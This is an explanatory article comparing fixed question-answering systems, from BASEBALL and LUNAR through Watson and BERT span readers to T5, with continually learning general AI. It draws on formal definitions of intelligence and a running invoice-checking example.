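# Question-answering systems and general learners: two routes to general AI

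## What it means for a machine to answer questions and to learn

Question answering is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to answer questions in ordinary language, often using an accompanying text. General learning is the wider aim of building a machine that can pick up tasks nobody prepared it for, as people do. According to AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study, the field has from its beginning sought both systems that excel at one task and systems with the flexibility of a human mind. The text models of the 2020s brought question answering and general learning closer together, because a single model now answers questions on almost any subject and also carries out long pieces of work. Researchers disagree about what such models still lack. Some expect larger models and more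 training to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others argue that a system must keep learning after its release, from its own experience and from the people it works with. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "learning" and "AGI" each have more than one meaning.

A small office job illustrates the difference. A wholesaler checks every supplier's invoice against the purchase order before paying. Staff accept price differences of up to two per cent, except for one haulier whose fuel surcharge changes weekly, and a manager signs every invoice for the northern depot. Nobody has written these habits down. On Monday the firm gives the same pile of invoices to a new employee and to a question-answering program, both new to the job.

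### Weights, training and use

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a sentence encoded as numbers, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on the input and on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Training sets the weights. For each example, a training program runs the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers normally stop training before they release a model, so answering users' questions doesn't change its weights.

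In supervised learning, people attach the right answer to every example. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these answers. The system acts, often in a simulation, and receives a score, called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI before founding Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The model may take many thousands of steps to produce a solution. The solution gets a single grade, which is used to train every step, so the model learns nothing from a long task until it has finished an attempt. For the invoices, the reward might be whether the month's accounts balance.

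The new employee has no switch between training and use. She learns in the same hours in which she works.

### Answering as a fixed function

*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives the standard definition of the task. Developers collect many examples, each made up of a passage *p*, a question *q* and an answer *a*, and train a predictor *f* such that

$$a = f(p, q)$$

A majority of native speakers must agree that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) uses the same formula with different letters and sorts the tasks by the form of the answer: filling in a blank, choosing from given options, selecting part of the passage, or writing a free-form answer.

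A question-answering system is a program that maps a question, often with a source text, to an answer. This mapping does not change after training, so the same question and text produce the same answer (or the same distribution of answers, if the program is partly random), regardless of what users have told it in the meantime. Developers usually test such a system on questions from the same collection as the training questions but kept out of training.

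A good grade of this kind can be misleading. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports an experiment that trained models on each of five datasets and tested them on all five. The models seemed to find answers partly by looking for words that the question and the passage shared. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) likewise found that models had fitted the quirks of particular datasets. The limit was even clearer outside the laboratory. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams, Arel and colleagues pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2011) that moving it to health care or call centres would take significant reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

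Given an invoice as the passage, the answering program can probably find the total. "Should we pay this?" is harder, because the answer depends on the haulier's surcharge, which the invoice does not mention. If someone pastes the surcharge rule above the invoice, a good program will apply it. But doing so does not change *f*, so the rule must be pasted in again for the next invoice, whereas the employee needed to be told only once.

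### Measuring a general learner

A general learner is a system that can learn tasks its makers did not prepare it for, and the natural way to measure one is by how fast it learns them. Researchers have tried to make this idea exact with two formal definitions.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal summary of many earlier definitions: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They model everything as an exchange of signals. An agent sends actions, and an environment sends back observations and rewards. In their Two Coins Game the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. The universal intelligence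 of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2 to the power −*K*(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

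The sum needs weights because a plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

Narrow systems rank near the bottom under the formula. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets high reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation.

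Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it does not directly provide a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. This objection matters in practice because the tasks people care about need not have short descriptions. Office work with many unwritten exceptions, for example, has a long one. Legg and Hutter themselves doubted that a human would necessarily score well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

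Their measure also counts reward without asking where the ability to earn it came from. An agent with the best policy for every common environment built in would outscore one that had to find each policy out. The definition in Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, charges for exactly that head start. François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill alone shows little about a machine, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks:

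$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task *T*, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value we place on doing so. *C* is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and *P* with the subscript *C* is the probability of that course. The fraction is the main part of the formula. Its denominator contains the system's priors *P*, the relevant information it started with, and its experience *E*, the relevant new information it received during practice. Its numerator contains the generalisation difficulty *GD*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far a good solution departs from what the system began with and from the simplest program that would have done well during practice.

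Chollet illustrates that difficulty with points on a line. A learner is given two points, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the new point correctly.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the employee and a training run reach the same skill on the invoices, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.2 and priors of 0.5 in both cases. If she needed experience worth 0.3, her ratio is 0.2/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. If the training run needed experience worth 1.5, because it had to process the same facts many times, its ratio is 0.2/(0.5 + 1.5), or 0.1.

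The comparison is with a training run rather than the answering program because Chollet attributes intelligence only to the process that learns. He separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen version of its abilities at one task. An answering program with fixed weights and no notes is a skill program. The learning was done earlier, by the training procedure and the engineers who ran it. AI100 makes the same distinction about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, since a general method produced a player that could only play Go.

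Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and it also relies on quantities that testers can only approximate. It leaves out computing time and energy, so a system that needed three examples and a year of calculation would do well. In practice, researchers apply it through his ARC-AGI puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Those who judge systems by performance can reply that an employer who wants invoices checked has little reason to care whether the ability came from three examples or from a trillion words of text. That reply holds as long as the job stays within what the text covered.

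### Two meanings of AGI

Sutskever told Patel that the term AGI arose as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. People responded by asking for a general AI that could do everything. Pretraining, the broad first stage in which a model learns to predict text, then seemed to offer this, since more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. Sutskever thinks the ideas of AGI and pretraining together overshot the target, because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. Patel restated this as the difference between a finished mind that can do every job in the economy and a mind that can learn to do every job. Sutskever agreed, and he wants to build the second kind.

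The written record supports about half of this history. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, a coauthor of the DeepMind paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's use. That book's definition already included learning to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Adams and colleagues did set AGI against narrow AI, as Sutskever remembers, but they took their goal from Nils Nilsson, who in 2005 called for "educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of human jobs. The first requirement on their list was that a new task should need no reprogramming. So the early users of the term mostly wanted a system that could learn, and the overshoot came with later usage. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems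 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open whether the systems learn anything after release.

Many definitions now combine performance and learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the breadth and depth of human cognitive skill and lists the continual learning of new information as one of several components. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, prefer to separate the two. They favour learning because it can be measured by the speed of adaptation, whereas a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing set of tests. They also go further than Sutskever and deny that humans are general even as learners. Magnus Carlsen's play is the best that human learning has achieved in chess, yet ordinary chess software beats him easily. Demis Hassabis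 and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains have limited amounts of each. The dispute hardly matters for the wholesaler, since people can easily learn to check invoices.

The wholesaler example shows how the two meanings of AGI differ. A system that could do every job would handle the haulier's invoice correctly on Monday, which seems impossible because no training text contains the firm's unwritten habits. One that could learn every job might get the invoice wrong on Monday but be reliable by the end of the month. Someone who favours the first meaning can fairly reply that a sufficiently capable model would read the old ledgers, ask a colleague about the odd cases and then proceed. But the model would then be learning,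 which raises the question of where it would store what it had found out.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

A text model in use can store information in three places: its context window, an external memory and its weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls them working memory, explicit external memory and parametric memory.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation and any documents. If a supervisor types in the surcharge rule, the model can use it immediately. This is called in-context learning. The model loses the rule when the session ends. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but a longer window still doesn't store anything from one session to the next.

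External memory consists of notes or records stored outside the model, which software later reads back into the context. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system retrieves a relevant note, the fixed model acts on it, and the system revises its notes based on the result. The model's behaviour changes because the text in its context changes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights used a store of corrections to solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes stores that fill up with stale and low-quality entries until retrieval gets worse, so a system has to learn which entries to discard.

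What a model learns in its weights lasts, needs no lookup, and carries over to tasks that no note mentions. But weights are also the hardest place to make a small, local change. One set of weights may serve millions of users, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the weights can't distinguish between them. If the two-per-cent rule were trained into the weights for this wholesaler, the model could also apply it to a neighbouring firm for which it is wrong.

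Researchers disagree about whether keeping notes counts as learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it does not, because each session begins from the same weights and the model's competence without the notes never improves. If the employee lost her notebook after six months, she could still check invoices quickly and spot a strange one, whereas the model without its notes would be no better at the job than on its first day. Burnell and colleagues propose that testers judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, and stay neutral about how its memory works. By that standard, the model with its notes has learned the job if it handles next month's odd invoices better than it handled this month's.

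## How task-specific question-answering systems work

Programmers wrote the first question-answering programs entirely by hand, including the vocabulary, the grammar and the procedures that looked up an answer. Later systems replaced more and more of this handwork with training on examples. They could answer a far wider range of questions, but every design still had at least one part that fitted only one task.

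### Turning English into a database query

BASEBALL, a program from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, answered questions about one season of American League games, using the month, day, place, teams and scores of each game. *Baseball* (1961), by Green, Wolf and colleagues, describes how the program looked up each word of a question in a dictionary, worked out the grammar, and reduced the question to a "specification list" of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched for games that matched the known entries and returned the place.

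Some questions took two searches. To answer "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program first listed the teams that played on each day and counted them. It then searched this list for the days with a count of eight and counted those days.

The program could answer any question whose specification list used attributes and values it recognised, and no others. It did not accept "and", "or", "not", "most" or "highest", nor questions about sequences, such as whether the Red Sox ever won six games in a row. Green and colleagues regarded these restrictions as temporary. They also expected most of the program to work for other subjects, such as voting records, because the grammar routines used only parts of speech. But some dictionary entries contained small procedures specific to baseball, such as one that decided whether "Boston" meant the city or the team. Each new subject would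 need its own procedures, and the researchers admitted that they could not call the program general until someone had adapted it to another subject.

William Woods did make the switch, more than once. In Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, he describes applying one method of interpreting questions to airline timetables (without a working database behind it), then to the grammar his own program used, and then to moon rocks. The moon-rock system, LUNAR, let geologists query the chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 samples without learning how the database stored them. It translated each question into a short program. To find out whether sample S10046 contains the mineral olivine, it would run

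(TEST (CONTAIN S10046 OLIV))

LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 analyses. In a 1971 demonstration it answered 78 per cent of questions correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of problems with grammar or meaning. This was a good result for the time, although the organisers accepted only questions about the contents of the database and excluded comparisons. LUNAR never went into regular use.

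Woods showed that the grammar and the method of interpretation could be reused for other subjects, but the vocabulary of the short programs was specific to one subject. Someone had to write the CONTAIN procedure for this particular table, along with a procedure for every other relation, class and command. For the wholesaler's invoices, a programmer would have to write a procedure for "surcharge" before anyone could ask about one.

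### Watson and the quiz show

Nobody can write such procedures for every subject on *Jeopardy!*, whose clues range over history, science, films and puns. When IBM took up the challenge, it already had a question-answering system, which four people had developed over six years for an annual research contest called TREC. That system got about a third of TREC questions right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) report in *Building Watson* that after four weeks of adaptation it got 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. They say more tuning would have helped, but the system had lost most of its accuracy even though both tasks consisted mostly of short factual questions.

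Watson, the replacement, relied on searching text. Looking up answers directly in databases worked for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. The clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" illustrates the stages.

The first stage analyses the question. Watson parses the clue and looks for its focus, the part that the answer would replace, which here is "He". It also looks for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. About 12 per cent of clues, including the "He" clue, have no such word, so Watson has to infer the type from context.

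Next, Watson searches its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts (it had no web access during play) and extracts several hundred candidate answers. The designers wanted many candidates because no later stage could recover an answer that the search had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of questions. A quick scoring step then selects roughly 100 candidates for closer examination.

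Watson now gathers evidence for each remaining candidate by adding its name to the query and searching again. For "Nixon" it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assess this evidence. One counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving rare words more weight. Another measures the longest similar sequence, such as the date. "Ford" would score almost the same as "Nixon" on these two measures, since both names are in the same sentence. A third program compares who did what to whom. The answer to the clue is the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon, so "Ford" scores lower.

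The last stage merges different names for the same answer and ranks the remaining candidates. To decide how much each scorer should count, IBM's engineers ran Watson on questions with known answers and trained a model to combine the scores. They trained separate versions for different classes of question, since a scorer that helps with facts may be useless for rhymes. The model produces a ranking and a confidence, which estimates how likely the top answer is to be right. Watson used that confidence to decide whether to press the buzzer.

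A system playing Jeopardy! does much better if it can judge how likely each of its answers is to be right. Take two systems that each know 40 answers out of 100. If the first can tell which ones it knows, it can answer the 50 questions it is most confident about and get 40 right, or 80 per cent. The second can't tell, so it will be right 40 per cent of the time however few questions it attempts. By 2010 Watson was answering 70 per cent of clues and getting about 85 per cent of those right. Winning human players typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right, though the figures are not quite comparable, because people had to beat each other to the buzzer. An early version of Watson took two hours per question on one processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds. Watson beat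 the two champions after what Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, describes as almost four years of intensive work.

### Moving Watson to other questions

In 2008 IBM also tested Watson on the TREC questions again. Without adaptation, it got about 35 per cent right. The team then spent a few weeks adding question-analysis parts from two older TREC systems, and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent. When the team repeated the test in 2010, adaptation raised accuracy from 51 to 67 per cent. Adams and colleagues' comparison with brain surgery is therefore too harsh for a change of this size. Most of the system stayed the same, and retraining the final stage adjusted how much weight each scorer received. But the engineers still had to choose the new parts, and someone had to supply questions with known answers.

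Moving Watson to medicine was a bigger step. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013) set out a plan for a system to help doctors weigh possible explanations and the evidence for each, and reported first results. William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, summarised and criticised the results in *Chapter Nine* on The Health Care Blog. IBM gave Watson medical reference works, including the Merck Manual, and trained it on 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for trainee physicians. A typical question asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is APC). In a test on 188 new questions, the right answer was among Watson's top ten answers for 49 per cent of them before adaptation and 77 per cent afterwards.

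That is a real gain, but ten guesses per question is a much easier standard than the single answer *Jeopardy!* allows. Hersh also complained that the paper did not include the 188 test questions, test whether Watson changed any doctor's decision, or compare Watson with an ordinary search engine. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the answer each time. Doctor's Dilemma is also a quiz much like *Jeopardy!*. The reference books and training questions were new, but the form of the task had hardly changed. Watson still had to give short factual answers to short questions, whereas a doctor may have to work from vague symptoms and a contradictory medical record.

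### Readers that point to a span of text

A specialist had to write each of Watson's many scorers. A neural reader replaces them with one network that learns from examples how a question relates to a passage. The network needs many examples, but most hand-made collections of the time were small. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid online workers to create a larger one. The workers saw one paragraph of a Wikipedia article at a time, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words, and highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each. The web page disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from repeating the paragraph's phrases. The resulting Stanford Question Answering Dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

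Every answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the given paragraph, which makes answers easy to grade. The usual grade, F1, combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the system predicted. If the correct answer is "gravity" and the system gives "under gravity", the shares are one half and one, and F1 is 2 × (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Rajpurkar and colleagues' own statistical model averaged an F1 of 51 per cent, and people averaged 86.8 per cent.

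Choosing a span means choosing two words, the first and the last. *BERT* (2018) gives a widely used way of doing it, with a pretrained network of the same name. The network reads question and passage together and produces for each passage word *i* a list of numbers, the vector *T* with subscript *i*, which represents the word in its context. Fine-tuning on SQuAD adds just two new vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends. The dot product of *S* and a word's vector (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) is that word's start score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

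$$P^{\text{start}}_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}$$

The same formula with *E* gives the probability that a word is the end. The reader then picks the span from word *i* to word *j* that maximises

$$S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i$$

The condition stops the span from ending before it starts. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end in each example.

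Suppose an invoice reads "Pay 480 euros by Friday" and the question is how much the firm owes. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 480 | 3 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.23 |
| euros | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.62 |
| by | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Friday | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 |

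The span "480 euros" scores 3 + 3 = 6, and "480" alone scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the reader returns "480 euros". *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) describes choosing the span with the largest product of the two probabilities. Both methods give the same answer because all spans in a passage share the same denominators. Here the products are about 0.46 for "480 euros" and 0.17 for "480".

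This worked very well on SQuAD, where a single large BERT model reached an F1 of 90.9, when the standard estimate for people had risen to 91.2. But the formula can only select one continuous span of the passage. If two separate items on an invoice are late, one span cannot name both without including everything between them, and that 2019 paper had to extend the design to handle such answers. If the right answer is "no", or the sum of two lines, it may not appear in the passage at all.

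A reader also needs the right passage. In open-domain question answering, where the answer could be anywhere in a large collection, a search engine called a retriever looks for it. The retriever compares the question with every document, either by shared words, with rare ones counting for more, or by turning both into vectors and measuring how close they are. It then passes the few best matches to the reader. *Knowledge-Aided Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) uses a BERT reader that extracts a candidate span from each document, choosing it by the same product of start and end probabilities.

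As in Watson, the system cannot recover if the search misses the right passage. If the retriever finds a suitable passage for 80 per cent of questions and the reader gets 80 per cent of those right, the whole system will be right about 64 per cent of the time. The start probabilities in a passage always add up to one, even if the passage contains no answer, so a high probability may mean only that the other words scored lower. The designer therefore has to add another way to compare spans across documents. The main advantage of this design is that anyone can update the system's facts by editing the documents, without retraining. External memory for current models works on the same principle.

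### Sentences that look like answers

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether the readers' high scores meant that they had learned to read. The researchers added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the right answer stayed the same. For example, one paragraph said that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading model correctly answered "John Elway", but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

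A mostly automatic process produced these sentences. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program swaps names and numbers for similar ones and some other words for their opposites, so ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a false answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 rules to combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers then correct the grammar and remove any sentence that would change the correct answer to the original question.

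In the main test, Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each question and kept whichever lowered the model's score most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but taking the worst of several attempts penalises occasional carelessness in people, and perhaps in models too. A second test, which added one sentence chosen at random, gives a fairer comparison. Human scores fell only 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. In the main test, 96.6 per cent of the wrong answers given by the four models studied most closely came from the added sentence.

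The models did better when a run of words from the question appeared verbatim in the original paragraph. This fits the finding in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that models rely on shared words. Matching words works well on normal SQuAD paragraphs, which seldom contain a second sentence written to look like the answer, so training only on such paragraphs does little to make a model learn anything more.

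Jia and Liang retrained one model with distracting sentences in its training data, and its score on the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the attack slightly, putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and using different false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a particular set of names.

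Business documents come close to this kind of text, even if Wikipedia articles do not. A supplier's statement may list last month's total under this month's, or two deliveries that differ by one digit. All sixteen models predate BERT, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how later models would perform. The retraining result is more general because it concerns what a model can learn from a training set. The retrained model became robust to the examples it had seen, but hardly at all to a close variant.

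### What a new task requires

Each new design needed less manual work, but adapting a system to a new task still meant working on the labels, the output format, or the source of knowledge, and often all three.

| System | Source of knowledge | Output | Work needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASEBALL | Table of one season's games | Matching entries, or yes or no | New table, dictionary meanings and some procedures |
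| LUNAR | Table of rock analyses and an index of documents | Lists, counts, averages, or yes or no | New vocabulary, and code for each relation, class and command |
| Watson | Stored texts and some databases | Ranked short answers with confidences | New texts, some new components, and questions with known answers |
| Span reader | The passage it receives | One stretch of that passage | New labelled spans, or a new output stage if the answer is not a span |
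| Retriever and reader | A collection of documents | One stretch of one document | New documents, and often new labels for both parts |

The wholesaler's job would need all of this. The system has to output "pay", "hold" or "ask someone", none of which is a span of an invoice. A developer could replace the two vectors *S* and *E* with a classifier that chooses between the three, but would then need many past invoices, each labelled with the right decision. A retriever couldn't find the firm's habits because they aren't written down. The general text models that replaced these systems removed much of the rebuilding, since a user can describe a new task in words, but they still need a source of information about the firm's habits.

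A new employee who lacked information would ask for it. Green and colleagues saw the value of this in 1961. They knew of five meanings for the question of whether the Red Sox won "most of their games in July", and thought that letting the computer ask the user questions was "likely to be the most powerful improvement". Woods built a little of this into TRIPSYS, a travel-planning system of the 1970s, which prompted users for details they had left out. But such prompts cover only the gaps that a programmer has foreseen. Watson's designers still listed a dialogue about missing information among their aims for medicine. A span reader cannot ask anything, because it can only output a piece of the passage.

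These systems could hardly act either. LUNAR could change entries in its database on request, and Watson could buzz, pick clues and place bets, using a game strategy that IBM trained partly by reinforcement learning. Each system was limited to a fixed set of actions in one setting. None could telephone the haulier or try a different approach when the first failed.

These systems also didn't improve when a user told them they were wrong. Someone could correct a fact by editing LUNAR's table or adding a document to a retriever's collection. But to correct how a system answered, a programmer had to rewrite a procedure, or a developer had to collect more examples and train it again. A correction from the wholesaler's clerk would provide only one example, while SQuAD contained more than 100,000.

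## How one text model came to handle many tasks as questions

A span reader cannot translate a sentence because its output stage can only select words from a passage. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers removed such task-specific parts by writing the task into the input as a question or an instruction. They then found that a model trained only to predict ordinary text could carry out many of these tasks without labelled examples, or with a few examples placed before the question.

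### Any task as a question

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook pointed out that almost any task can be posed as a question. They wanted to test separate reasoning skills, and one-word answers are easy to grade. Their simulator moved characters and objects around a small world and described the events in short sentences. It produced 20 sets of questions, known as the bAbI tasks. In one set, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and the system has to say where the football is. Others involve counting, simple deduction or finding a route between rooms.

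The best system was a memory network, which stores each sentence of the story and searches for those relevant to the question. With 1,000 training questions per task and a separate copy for each task, it averaged 93 per cent and reached the pass mark of 95 per cent on 16 of the 20 tasks. A single copy trained on all 20 tasks averaged 92 per cent, so sharing one network reduced accuracy very little. But the training data also marked which sentences supported each answer, and real data seldom includes this. Route finding remained hard in the common question format, with the separate copy scoring 36 per cent and the shared copy 19 per cent.

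McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, applied the idea to ten existing tasks, including translation, summarising and turning a request into a database query. Each example in their collection, decaNLP, has a context, a question and an answer, and the question tells the network which task to perform. A year later, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used a short prefix instead of a question in a Google model called T5. Here are two tasks in both forms, with invented sentences:

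| Task | decaNLP form | T5 form | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Context: The invoice is correct. Question: What is the translation from English to German? | translate English to German: The invoice is correct. | Die Rechnung ist korrekt. |
| Classification (does one sentence follow from another?) | Context: Premise: The haulier raised its prices. Question: Hypothesis: The haulier now charges more. Entailment, neutral, or contradiction? | mnli premise: The haulier raised its prices. hypothesis: The haulier now charges more. | entailment |

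McCann and colleagues' network needed an output stage that could serve all ten tasks. It chooses each output word *w* with the probability

$$p(w) = \gamma\, p_v(w) + (1-\gamma)\left[\lambda\, p_c(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_q(w)\right]$$

The three probabilities on the right correspond to three sources of words: a general vocabulary (*v*), the context (*c*) and the question (*q*). The network calculates new values of γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, for every word. If γ is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the vocabulary gets 10 per cent of the weight, the context 18 per cent and the question 72 per cent. Without instructions on which source suited which task, the network learned to copy from the context for SQuAD, take German words from the vocabulary and copy class names from the question.

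Copying class names made the network a little more flexible than an ordinary classifier. For film reviews, decaNLP's question was "Is this review negative or positive?", according to *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022). When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", accuracy fell only slightly.

They described the shared network as comparable to ten separate ones. The total scores support this, at 572 for the shared network and about 586 for the separate ones, but some individual scores differed widely in both directions. On a test of finding relations that were absent from the training data, the shared network scored 34.7, compared with 15.6 for the separate network. In translation, it scored 13.7, compared with 25.5, on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

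T5 simplified the output further by writing every answer one token at a time, even for SQuAD. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) took the largest T5, with 11 billion weights, and trained it on eight datasets in four formats: spans, free-form answers, multiple choice, and yes or no. They added no prefix, so the network had to infer the kind of answer from the question itself. It performed about as well as eight models each trained on a single dataset, and it also did well on 12 datasets it had not been trained on. Much of what a model learns about reading evidently carries over from one answer format to another.

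UnifiedQA still depended on more than 380,000 labelled training examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) doubted that training on labelled datasets could go much further. A model ordinarily needs hundreds or thousands of training examples to generalise well. When the aim is to generalise across tasks, each dataset counts as only one example, and the two most ambitious projects of the time had used 10 and 17 datasets. People could hardly create datasets fast enough to reach the thousands.

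### Predicting the next word

Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, turned to text that nobody had labelled. A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text *x*, made up of tokens *s*, by predicting each token from the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

The text needs no separate labels, because the correct prediction is the token that comes next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

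Predicting varied text well takes more than grammar. One page in the training data quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French word, "parfum". A model that has learned some French will give "parfum" a higher probability. Similarly, knowing facts helps a model predict a page of quiz answers, and being able to summarise helps it predict the summary that follows an article. Radford and colleagues described translation more formally as giving a high probability to the right French sentence after an instruction and an English sentence. If such a sequence occurs in the training text, its probability is already part of the product above. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also perform every task that the text demonstrates.

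Real models are far from perfect. A task that seldom appears in the text has little effect on the average loss, so training does less to improve performance on rare tasks than on common ones. In early experiments, the researchers also found that models learned tasks much more slowly from such text than from labelled examples.

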